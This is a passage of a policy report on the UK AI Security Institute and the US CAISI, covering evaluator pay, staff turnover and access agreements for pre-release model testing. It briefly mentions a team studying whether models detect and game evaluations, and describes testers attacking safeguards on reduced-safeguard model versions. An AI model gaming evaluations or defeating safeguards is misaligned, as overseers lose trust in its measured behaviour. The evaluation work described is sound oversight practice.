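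The center also made a broader appeal for experts, which NIST published on December 19 and Smith (2026) reported in March 2026 in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. The center asked software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and cyber experts to fill in a short form. This wasn't a job application, and anyone who wanted the research scientist post still had to apply through USAJOBS. The center described itself as a "startup within government" and had seventeen tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan, from testing biological capabilities to measuring political bias in foreign models. On its small budget, it could afford only a few specialists for each task.

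The timing of these notices reflects a freeze on hiring civilian federal employees, which President Trump imposed on the day he took office in January 2025. The freeze exempted national security, immigration enforcement and public safety. He extended it twice, to mid-October, and the December vacancy opened seven weeks later. Direct-hire authority speeds up hiring that an agency already has permission to do, so it is of little use during a freeze.

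Britain's institute depends on exceptions that a regulator outside ministers' control could tighten or withdraw. The American center uses an established legal authority, but a president can stop new hiring across the government in a day.

### What the jobs pay

The UK institute pays technical staff a base salary in line with civil service grades, plus a technical talent allowance, which employees receive in the same monthly paycheck and can spend as they like. The allowance lets the institute offer more than the grade would permit without raising pay for everyone else in that grade. Its technical posts are also outside the pay framework that the government uses for its other digital and data specialists.

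The advertised packages did not change between 2025 and 2026:

| Level | Total package, 2025 and 2026 | Base in 2025 | Base in 2026 | Allowance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
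| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

Base pay rose by 8% to 12%, depending on the level, and the institute cut the allowance by the same amount in pounds. A researcher at the top level received £145,000 in both years, which is a pay cut after inflation. Only pensions improved, because the government contributes 28.97% of base pay and nothing on the allowance. Its contribution for someone at Level 7 rose from about £19,900 to £21,600 a year.

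The pension rule also makes the allowance cheaper for the government than salary. If the whole £145,000 were base pay, the government would owe about £42,000 in pension contributions, nearly twice what it owes with the allowance. At the top level, the institute's civil service pension is based on only about half of a recruit's pay, which affects how it compares with a company's pension.

The allowance creates a large pay gap inside the AI Security Institute. The institute needs people who can get findings to ministers as well as people who can produce them, but it pays its policy staff ordinary civil service rates. Its *Strategy Lead* advertisement offered £54,415, less than the lowest technical package, for a policy post that called for a deep understanding of how Whitehall works. Some jobs on the border between technical and non-technical work get the higher rate. The *Technical Programme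 Manager* advertisement offered between £85,000 and £135,000.

The UK institute's technical pay is good by the standards of other British public employers. In October 2026, The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a senior post at the national institute for data science and AI. The UK institute's top package of £145,000 is 26% above the upper figure, although the Turing post is permanent. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026) reported a better-paid government post, for someone to promote and track the use of AI across departments. Its maximum salary is £18,000 above the top of the UK institute's advertised scale for researchers.

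The American center has no separate allowance. It advertised a job at $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025 and another at $121,785 to $197,200 in February 2026. Both ends of the range rose by 1%, matching that year's general federal pay increase. The top of each range is the legal cap on ordinary federal salaries, which Congress ties to the pay of a grade of senior political appointees. NIST can't pay a higher salary, even to an exceptional candidate during a severe shortage.

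The EU's AI Office has less room to adjust pay for a particular specialty. It has hired many of its technical specialists as contract agents, on a pay scale shared across the EU institutions. These staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, so their gross salaries aren't directly comparable with British or American ones.

### The gap with developers

The natural comparison is with what the same people could earn from a developer. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI commonly advertised salaries of around $300,000 or more for research engineers in San Francisco, with company shares on top. That is a rough benchmark for advertised salary, and actual offers vary a great deal. Converting pounds at a round $1.30 gives these ratios:

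| Government post | Advertised pay | Share of a $300,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, lowest package | £65,000 (about $85,000) | 28% |
| UK institute, top package | £145,000 (about $189,000) | 63% |
| US center, lowest salary | $121,785 | 41% |
| US center, highest salary | $197,200 | 66% |

The ratios probably overstate what junior staff give up, because many people the institute hires at Level 3 couldn't yet get a $300,000 job. They understate what senior staff give up, because a principal scientist who qualifies for £145,000 could expect a developer to pay well above the bottom of its range. Developers also tend to pay less in London than in San Francisco, so the British gap is smaller for someone determined to stay in London.

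Shares widen the gap further, because neither government can offer anything similar. As an illustration, a developer might offer a senior researcher $300,000 in salary and shares worth another $300,000 a year, which wouldn't be extravagant. The top American government salary is 66% of the developer's salary alone but 33% of the whole offer, and the top British package falls from 63% to 31%. Shares in a private company are risky and hard to sell, and employees usually earn them over several years, so a cautious person might value them at much less than their stated price.

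The British civil service has acknowledged the problem in other technical work. The Commission's 2024 review describes a department that needed a systems engineer who knew how to run untrusted code safely. It couldn't match industry salaries, so it borrowed one on secondment. A secondment can get around the pay scale because the outside employer may keep paying the engineer's usual salary. This arrangement would suit an evaluation body less well if the employer were a developer whose models it tests.

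### What recruits get besides money

The institute tries to make up the difference with other benefits. Its advertisements promise early access to several companies' frontier models, plenty of computing power, and freedom to do research without pressure to ship a product. Recruits can publish, work with outside teams and deal directly with the Prime Minister's AI adviser. They also get at least 25 days of annual leave, five days a year for learning, and paid parental leave. A person who takes the top American government salary over a $300,000 offer gives up about $103,000 a year before tax, so these benefits must be worth at least that much to them.

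AI developers offer some of the same benefits. A researcher at a developer sees that company's newest model before any government does, and often has more computing power and knows how the company trained the model. Companies also offer generous leave. Only a public body can offer a view across rival companies and a direct role in government decisions. A researcher has good reason to work at the institute if they want to know whether an attack on one developer's safeguards also works on another's, but not if they mainly want to train better models.

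The institute has clearly persuaded some people with good alternatives. Its red team's advertisement mentions colleagues who came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the 15 appointments in 2025 show that it can fill senior technical jobs. But the institute could have made the same hires even if nine out of ten candidates had turned it down over pay. The share of offers that candidates accept, and where the others went instead, would be much better evidence.

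Pre-release access to models is one reason to work at the institute, so the job becomes less attractive when developers interrupt that access, as they did in autumn 2026. The American center is also less attractive to scientists who want others to read their work, because it decided to stop publishing safety findings. A government that pays a third or two-thirds of the market rate needs to protect these benefits as carefully as salaries, because it can't quickly replace them with cash.

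### Would higher pay help?

Some officials worry that high salaries attract people who care more about the money than the work. The best evidence on this comes from experiments in jobs very different from AI research. In 2011 the Mexican government recruited development officers for poor municipalities and let three economists, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi, randomize the advertised wage. Some recruitment sites offered 5,000 pesos a month and others 3,750. The higher wage drew applicants with better test scores and higher previous earnings, and they were no less motivated by public service. It also made candidates more likely to accept an offer. The economists estimated that a 1% rise in pay increased the supply of recruits by about 2%.

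Another experiment gives more support to the worry. Erika Deserranno varied what a charity in Uganda told potential community health workers about their likely earnings. The prospect of higher earnings attracted more applicants and helped fill vacancies, but discouraged some of the most socially motivated people. The job was new there, and candidates seem to have taken the pay as a sign of what kind of job it was.

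Neither result fully applies to AI researchers. The pay difference in the Mexican experiment was a third, whereas the top British package would have to rise by well over half to reach $300,000. Applicants to the institute also already know a lot about the job, so they would have less reason to judge its purpose from the pay. The Mexican experiment seems more relevant, since it concerned salaried government posts and candidates with other options. It suggests that a partial increase would still help, because a government doesn't have to match developers' pay to win over somebody who is already close to accepting.

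In Britain, fairness is a bigger obstacle to raising pay than money. If the institute paid all 100 of its technical staff £145,000, the bill would be £14.5 million, or 22% of its £66 million annual funding. Doubling their pay to £290,000 would still leave more than half the budget. But a researcher on that salary would earn far more than the senior officials in charge of the institute, and other departments with shortages of engineers or doctors would ask for the same treatment.

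In the US, the budget is the tighter limit on hiring. If the center spent nothing on benefits, computing or offices, its $10 million would pay for about 50 people at the federal pay ceiling, or 33 at $300,000 each.

Congress has lifted the pay ceiling before, for agencies that compete with Wall Street for staff. A 1989 law let the main banking regulators set their own pay scales, and the Securities and Exchange Commission gained similar freedom in 2002, after years of losing lawyers and accountants to private firms. These agencies can pay experienced specialists more than the top of the center's range. Most banking regulators also collect fees or assessments from the industry they oversee, so they can raise salaries without drawing on appropriations shared with other programs. The center has no such income, so if Congress gave it a separate pay scale but left its budget at $10 million, it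 could offer higher salaries but would have to hire fewer people.

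## Staff turnover and what remains when people leave

Higher pay at developers gives evaluators a reason to leave, but neither the UK institute nor the US center publishes its attrition rate. The available evidence is limited to figures for whole ministries and the careers of a few well-known people. Those careers show where evaluators go and what they take with them, but not how often they leave, because a junior researcher's resignation usually leaves no public record.

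### The missing attrition rate

The closest official figures for Britain cover the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent ministry until 2026. DSIT reported that 12.8% of its core staff left the department in 2025–26, including 6.3% who left the civil service, so about half of the leavers moved to another part of government. Turnover across the whole civil service was 6.9%, the lowest in five years, and 3.1% of officials resigned, according to Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*.

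The departmental rate of 12.8% is very little help in estimating the institute's own rate, because the institute's 100 or so technical staff made up less than 3% of the department's 3,648 core staff in March 2026. If 40 of those researchers had left during the year instead of 10, the departmental rate would have risen by only about 0.8 percentage points. It changed by that much between 2024–25 and 2025–26, when it fell from 13.6% to 12.8%.

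In answer to a written question in Parliament, the department said that 148 employees had left since its records began, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The department did not give a separate figure for the institute's staff.

The US center's turnover rate can't be calculated without a current headcount, and a single year's rate would mean little in so small a body. Suppose it had 12 staff, roughly its size in 2024, and each had a one-in-four chance of leaving in any year. It would lose three people in an average year, but by chance alone it would lose one or none in about one year in six, and five or more about as often. With the same chance of leaving, a body of 100 would record a rate between about 17% and 33% in most years, so even in London it would take several years of figures to tell a 25% attrition rate from a 30%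 one. The US center has also lost people for political reasons, which would make its recent figures a poor guide to ordinary turnover.

Better figures exist for developers, though they are easy to misread. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) used data from the research company Zeki on research and advanced-engineering staff. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these staff for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two for each departure. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

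These ratios depend on both retention and growth. If a company's staff grows by a share *g* in a year and it hires *r* people for each one who leaves, its attrition rate is *g* ÷ (*r* − 1). At two hires per departure, a company growing by 10% a year has 10% attrition, and one growing by 50% has 50%. DeepMind's ratio could therefore have fallen mostly because the company is expanding more slowly. Whatever the cause, the fall probably helps the UK institute recruit, since DeepMind is based in London and some of the people who leave it don't want to move to California.

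The institute hired 15 people by exception between April and September 2025, on 24-month terms. Those terms should end in 2027, and the number of people who stay on would provide a little more evidence about the institute's retention.

### Geoffrey Irving's arrival and departure

The best-documented departure is that of Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. He explained in *Why I joined AISI* that he had worked on AI for ten years and led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job. He joined mainly because he thought coordination between AI developers and the rest of society was important and had too few people working on it.

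He left DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director at the institute and started work in April 2024. Within days, he recalls in *Reflections on AISI*, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made that May. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, that 80% went to advising most of the institute's research teams. The other 20% went to alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably behave as intended.

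The job changed his mind about where safety research could happen. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical research to advise on policy, because only companies had the models and the scale to do it. He now calls this "a bad take". Some work needs a company's most advanced models, but he thinks companies' safety teams have settled on a fairly narrow set of strategies and that independent groups could try others.

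In 2026 he announced that he would leave the institute for family reasons, move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and found a nonprofit for alignment research. He called the institute his favorite job so far and said he had mixed feelings about leaving. He would stay on as an adviser, and he invited experienced research directors to apply for his job. His account does not suggest that he left because of pay or politics, and a higher salary in London would not have solved the problem he describes.

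Irving's nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution, merged part of the institute's alignment team with Timaeus, a small research group that studies how neural networks learn. Two of Resolution's other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the alignment team, and more of that team's researchers joined them. The nonprofit planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

Resolution has the money to hire AI researchers. In *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it promises pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it does not try to match the equity that AI developers offer. At $1.30 to the pound, the grant is worth nearly two years of the UK institute's current funding. Governments now compete for AI researchers with rich nonprofits as well as companies, and a nonprofit can offer public-minded researchers much of the same sense of purpose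 as government work.

A group departure does more damage than the same number of separate ones, because the people who could have explained the work leave too. In the earlier staff model, each person decides independently whether to leave, so when one member of a team goes, others are still there to explain the work. Group departures should be fairly common in research, since friends and close collaborators often want to keep working together.

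The institute's ability to test models probably suffered less than its alignment research. The alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million program of grants to outside researchers, whereas other teams attack safeguards or measure hacking skill. Irving's own departure affected more teams because he was advising most of them, though some had leaders who could carry on without him. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement that closed in June 2026, was for jobs on a team that studies whether models can detect and game evaluations. Joseph Bloom led the team and Irving advised it, so when Irving left it would lose his advice but not its manager. This modestly supports Irving's claim of a "deep bench". Good alignment research from people hired after the founders of Resolution had gone would support it better.

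### Other moves, in both directions

Holness-Tofts had come to government from nonprofits. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile by a research training program, says he built a headhunting tool for the careers charity 80,000 Hours that led to more than 50 hires in AI safety and governance. He then led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project. A research body also depends on people who don't do the research, and his replacement needs to know how to run a large grant program as well as something about AI.

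Tom Reed worked mostly on pre-deployment testing at the institute, then went to the AI policy think tank GovAI. In 2026 he became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, where he interviewed Irving. He can now explain evaluation to a large audience, but the institute has lost someone with experience doing it.

The institute has also gained senior people from developers. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between the two jobs (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). The appointment brought the institute's expertise to the center of government but left her less time for her work at the institute.

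People have also moved between the US center and other AI organizations. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, became the US center's head of AI safety in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic.

Some people who leave the institute stay in government. Oliver Ilott, its director until 2025, became an interim director general in DSIT. His successor, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont went back to GCHQ in August 2026, and UKTN reported that Henry de Zoete, who had helped to establish the institute, would replace him. The institute had three directors in little more than a year.

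This pace of turnover is not unusual in Whitehall. Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls* reported that about a third of senior civil servants left or changed roles in 2022–23, and that the Institute for Government, a think tank, had warned of the effect on institutional memory. An official with general skills can often learn a new post in a few months, but developers may release a new generation of models in that time, so a new director of the institute has less time to learn than most.

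### What leaves and what can stay

The hardest thing to replace is judgement about elicitation, the evaluators' term for drawing out a model's abilities. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks. An inexperienced tester might report that figure. Someone who has read hundreds of transcripts might notice that the model kept failing because it formatted its commands badly, give it a better tool, and raise the score to 60%. A minister needs the second figure, because a determined attacker would fix the formatting too.

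Evaluators can write down that trick, but the habit of suspecting that a low score is wrong is much harder to record. Resolution makes a similar point about research in general, describing the judgement needed to choose the right theorem or experiment as "tacit knowledge" that people acquire through long experience and intensive mentoring. A public body can pass on this judgement by having a junior researcher work beside a senior one for a year or two, but it loses the chance if the senior researcher leaves first.

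Staff can still draw on some of this judgement through Irving's advisory role. But an adviser answers the questions that staff think to ask, and inexperienced staff may not know that a result needs questioning. When Reed introduced him on the podcast as having advised government, Irving replied that he had been "part of the government". An employee attends the meetings and sees the transcripts, so they will sometimes spot a mistake that nobody asked about.

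Personal trust also leaves with the person. A safety researcher at a developer may speak frankly to a former colleague at the evaluation body, but cautiously to that colleague's replacement. The evaluation body can reduce this loss by giving each developer several contacts and introducing a successor before the old contact leaves.

Software is much easier to keep. Inspect, the institute's testing tool, makes a researcher turn an evaluation into code with three main parts:

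- a dataset, which contains the tasks;
- a solver, which sets how the model attempts them, including its instructions, its tools and the number of tries;
- a scorer, which grades the answers.

The program also logs each run. After a researcher resigns, a colleague can run that researcher's test on a new model within days and check the log to see how earlier models did.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has made Inspect open source, so outside researchers learn to use it without the institute paying for their training. AISI's 2026 job advertisement lists it alongside PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, as an example of software that research scientists should already know. Recruits with that experience can start useful work sooner. If the institute closed, outsiders could keep the software going, though someone would have to volunteer for the dull work of maintaining it.

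Inspect can't preserve the reasons for a researcher's choices unless the researcher records them. A successor may find that a test allows a model 50 attempts and not know whether that number came from careful trials or a guess. If new models need a different setup, the successor can easily change the number but may not know whether they should.

Task sets remain on a government server when staff leave, but they still lose value. Models get too good for them. Questions also leak into training data, and then a high score shows only that the model has seen the answers. Departures can also compromise the secret tests, because even an honest researcher who joins a developer will remember them. Cautious evaluators would retire some tasks after such a move, or make sure that no one person knows the whole set.

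Simulated networks, like the one the institute uses for its 32-step attack, need more upkeep. Engineers have to repair them, update the software, and make them harder to attack as models improve. If the builders leave without good documentation, their successors may find it quicker to start again. Written methods, such as the US center's draft practices for measuring uplift, cost almost nothing to store, and once published they remain available after any reorganization, though someone has to revise them to keep them current.

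Trained junior staff are the best protection against staff departures, because they can adapt the tools as well as run them. The institute hires people with a range of experience and gives them a stipend for learning. Irving recommends it to people early in their careers, partly for the mentoring. Resolution doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring. It admits that this may reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and that its own hiring may worsen the shortage of experienced ones. If other nonprofits do the same, the institute will train people and then lose them to other employers as soon as they become most useful.

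### A loss of public investment or a spread of expertise?

To a finance ministry, that arrangement looks like a subsidy. The public pays for a researcher's early mistakes, and another employer benefits from the experience. The government then has to hire and vet a replacement.

But the institute has also benefited from experience that companies paid for. Irving gained much of his at OpenAI and DeepMind. Many researchers would also refuse a government job if they expected it to rule out later ones, so a body that made leaving very hard would recruit fewer good people. And some people who leave still produce work that governments can use. Resolution says it will publish openly by default, after checking for findings that could help someone do harm, so the institute can read most of its former staff's research without paying their salaries.

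When technical staff leave government, how much the public still benefits from their expertise depends mainly on their next job. A researcher who moves to a nonprofit and publishes still contributes to public knowledge. One who joins a developer's safety team may make a widely used model safer, but the company decides what outsiders learn about that work. A former official who becomes a lobbyist may use contacts made in government against the government's interests.

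Matt Clifford's case has raised that last worry, although he advised the prime minister on AI and was not an evaluator. He left that post in July 2025 and by September 2026 had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* objected that he would use contacts he had gained as a champion of British companies to compete against them. He also planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

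Staff who leave spread their expertise, which is a benefit but a poor substitute for a team. The institute tested Mythos for ministers within days, which former staff in Berkeley could not have done, so it makes sense to count a leaver's later public work as a bonus.

### What research on regulators suggests

Turnover can also affect evaluations before anyone leaves, because an evaluator who hopes to join a company may treat it gently. Economists have looked for this effect among officials who move to the industries they oversee, a pattern known as the revolving door.

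Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later work for the law firms that file applications. The economists linked examiners' decisions to their later employers and compared how examiners treated applications from different firms. The comparison suits patent work because the office assigns applications within a technical field with little regard to who filed them.

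Patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They showed much of the same leniency to other firms that might have hired them, and the leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The resulting patents received fewer citations, a common measure of quality, which makes it less likely that the firms simply had better inventions.

David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi reached a more reassuring conclusion about bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They used a large sample of public résumés to trace moves between banks and federal or state regulators, and compared the timing with local banking conditions and enforcement. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. If banks had been rewarding leniency with jobs, regulators should have left more often when enforcement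 was weak. The economists thought banks were hiring people for their knowledge of complicated rules.

The findings about the job market for bank regulators probably carry over to AI. Regulators left in greater numbers when banking boomed, and their stays grew shorter over time, especially among the most educated. AI evaluators are also highly educated, and the AI industry is in an extraordinary boom. A public body should expect its worst retention when developers are growing fastest, which is also when it has the most new models to test.

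The patent result is harder to apply to evaluators. A single examiner can grant a valuable patent, whereas evaluators work in teams and can't approve or block a model. A tester who wants a job at a developer may also do better by finding an embarrassing flaw, because that demonstrates the skill the company needs. In 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues reported a similar pattern among lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later left for private law firms had, on the whole, pursued tougher enforcement.

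Favoritism looks harder to detect in AI evaluation than in patent examination. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect it because patent examiners dealt with many firms, including some that were unlikely to hire them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and almost any of them might hire a good evaluator. If evaluators went easy on every prospective employer, they would go easy on nearly every company they tested, and comparing companies would not reveal the favoritism. A better check would be to have people with no interest in an industry job repeat a sample of the tests, using the logs and the same task sets.

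Britain relies partly on its business appointment rules, which can restrict the work that senior civil servants take on for up to two years after they leave, and that more junior ones take on for up to one. In 2025–26, DSIT received 33 applications under the rules and approved them all, 12 with conditions. The figures don't show how many came from the institute.

Tighter rules would make recruitment harder. A one-year ban on working for any developer would be half as long as a researcher's 24-month appointment, and the people with the best industry offers would have the most reason to turn the government job down.

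## How governments get access to models before release

Even a fully staffed evaluation body needs the developer's consent to test a model before its release. The British and American governments seek that consent through voluntary agreements, some detailed and others little more than a promise made at a summit.

### What an access agreement has to settle

The developer usually signs a memorandum of understanding with the evaluation body or the ministry above it, recording what each side intends to do. Such memoranda are normally not legally binding, so neither side can sue if the other stops cooperating. American federal laboratories can also sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which the laboratory contributes staff and equipment, but no money, to a joint project and must protect the company's trade secrets. A developer that fears leaks has reason to prefer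 the contract, but a memorandum is quicker to write and easier to change.

The two sides then have to agree on what the developer will supply. The simplest option is interface access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and evaluators send it questions and read the answers, much as a paying customer would. The developer keeps control of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which a thief could copy. But the evaluators see the model with its safeguards on, so they can't easily tell whether the model is unable to answer a question or the safeguards are blocking the answer.

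Evaluators ask for a reduced-safeguard version of a model, a copy with some or all of the refusals and filters removed, because safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. Suppose a team puts 100 questions about making a pathogen to the ordinary version, which refuses 95 of them. The team learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about the model's knowledge. If the reduced-safeguard version then answers 80 of the same questions correctly, the team knows what an attacker would gain by defeating the safeguards. The team still needs the ordinary version to find out how hard it would be to defeat them.

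Developers can also share internal information. In September 2025, OpenAI described giving the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. When an attack fails, testers can then see which defense stopped it and target that defense next. The developer learns what to fix from a successful attack, but not how quickly an outsider would find the same weakness, because real attackers rarely have this information.

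The earlier evaluators start, the more time the developer has to fix the problems they find. But the version they test may also be less like the one the public gets, because later training can add abilities or weaken safeguards. If the developer gives them both versions, evaluators can test the early one thoroughly and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

Where a model is tested matters most for classified work. If evaluators type classified questions about weapons into a model on a company's ordinary servers, those questions may end up in the company's logs. They can avoid this by running the model in a secure facility, but the developer may then have to trust the government with the weights.

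An agreement should also settle who sees the findings. The developer needs them to make repairs, and other agencies or allied governments may want them too. Before publication, the developer will reasonably want to check the draft for trade secrets and for instructions that would help an attacker. Letting the developer delay publication while engineers fix a flaw is also easy to defend, but a veto over unwelcome conclusions would be much harder to accept because readers couldn't then trust the published reports.

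Finally, the two sides need to decide how the arrangement ends, including how much notice each must give and what happens to any copies of the model. A developer that has lost interest may not give notice, since it can leave the memorandum in force and release its next model without sharing it first.

### The American agreements

The US center signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST, its parent agency, described them as memoranda that would give the center access to major new models before and after release. The parties would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the center planned to work with the UK institute on feedback to the companies. Before the end of the year, the two governments had published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

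Under the Trump administration, the center kept these agreements but renegotiated them in line with the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* disclosed the changes on May 5, 2026, and announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

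Anthropic's agreement had survived both a change of president and a dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk about two months before the announcement. A developer can evidently keep working with one part of a government while in a dispute with another. The center's lack of authority over Anthropic may have helped, since the company gave up little by letting the center look at its models.

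The May announcement is the best public source for the terms of the agreements, which cover testing before release, assessment after release and other research. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across the government may take part and regularly give feedback through the center's TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. The companies receive information to help them improve their products, but any improvements are voluntary.

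The announcement also reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. That would average about two a month over the 20 months since the first agreements, a good pace for a center with $10 million a year. But the total may include evaluations of models already released, so it doesn't show how often developers gave access before release.

NIST has not published several important terms of the agreements. It gave no minimum testing period, expiry date or termination procedure, and it didn't explain who may publish findings or when a developer may decline to supply a version with reduced safeguards. It did say that the agreements were drafted to be flexible so that the parties could respond to advances in AI. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows what testing next year's models will need, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell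 when a company has broken its agreement.

The White House could stop the center from publishing its findings, whatever the agreements provide and even if no company objects. In June 2026, Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the center could continue evaluating models internally but that its ability to share the findings with the public was in doubt. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had been directed to stop publishing. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) praised the center's published comparisons of Chinese and American models and called its experts a trusted resource for leading developers.

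The government audience for the results has also changed. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. A developer that agreed in May to share a model with a measurement agency might reasonably wonder who will now see the results.

### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

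The commerce secretary had made the center the industry's main point of contact for testing. Less than a month after the May announcement, President Trump gave much of the responsibility for the most capable models to other agencies. His Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a new access arrangement. They had to consult the commerce secretary, who would act through NIST's director. A draft from May had not given the secretary even that role, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

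The order sets out a sequence:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a threshold for concern.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development crosses that threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
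5. The developer and the government together choose those partners.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the decision in the third step, rather than a civilian body like NIST. The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking skill. But the order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology could fall outside it. The US center's own agreements still matter for that kind of risk.

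The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that shared a model for three days would stay within the wording of the order. The period ends with release to partners, which may come well before release to the public, so officials could have more than a month to warn the developer about a flaw.

Industry and government had argued over the length. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, BGR reports, and some industry officials wanted 14. A simple calculation shows why both sides cared. Suppose a developer releases a major model every 120 days, needs a week to repair any serious flaw, and then gives evaluators three days to check the repair:

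| Access before release | Share of the release cycle | Days left for the first round of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (May draft) | 75% | 80 |
| 30 days (signed order) | 25% | 20 |
| 14 days (some companies' preference) | 12% | 4 |

A 90-day review period would keep each new model under review for most of the time before the next one was ready. A 14-day period would leave evaluators four days to connect their tools, investigate suspiciously low scores and find any flaws worth fixing. The compromise of 30 days gives a prepared team enough time for useful work.

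The order rules out using this section of it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also requires confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protections for the companies, but another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. A company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on another law or a separate agreement.

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but kept it private. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds were classified, but the framework itself was not. On August 4, White House staff went over the text with invited companies but did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so even those companies are largely relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on September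 9.

Sources at the August meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios for an earlier report, *Scoop* (2026). The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log who used them. Various administration officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to the public one, but leaves the developer less time to fix problems.

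The framework excludes open models, which is a serious gap. Testing before release is more valuable for open models because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer can correct a closed model on its own servers. But including open models would have covered few foreign ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, because it depends on voluntary cooperation.

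Secrecy weakened even the voluntary part. Industry sources told Semafor that companies officials hadn't briefed might decline to participate because they knew too little about the terms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026). There is a reasonable case for hiding the tests, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them. That reason doesn't apply to the length of the review, the rules for officials or the procedure for submitting a model.

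The text was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported. Axios reported that month that companies were unsure which models counted, who would review them and how to approach the government. One source said officials defined a frontier model by telling companies they would know when they were making one. A month later, Liu's analysis for the Federation of American Scientists found that the government still had not publicly defined a covered model or established criteria for a trusted partner.

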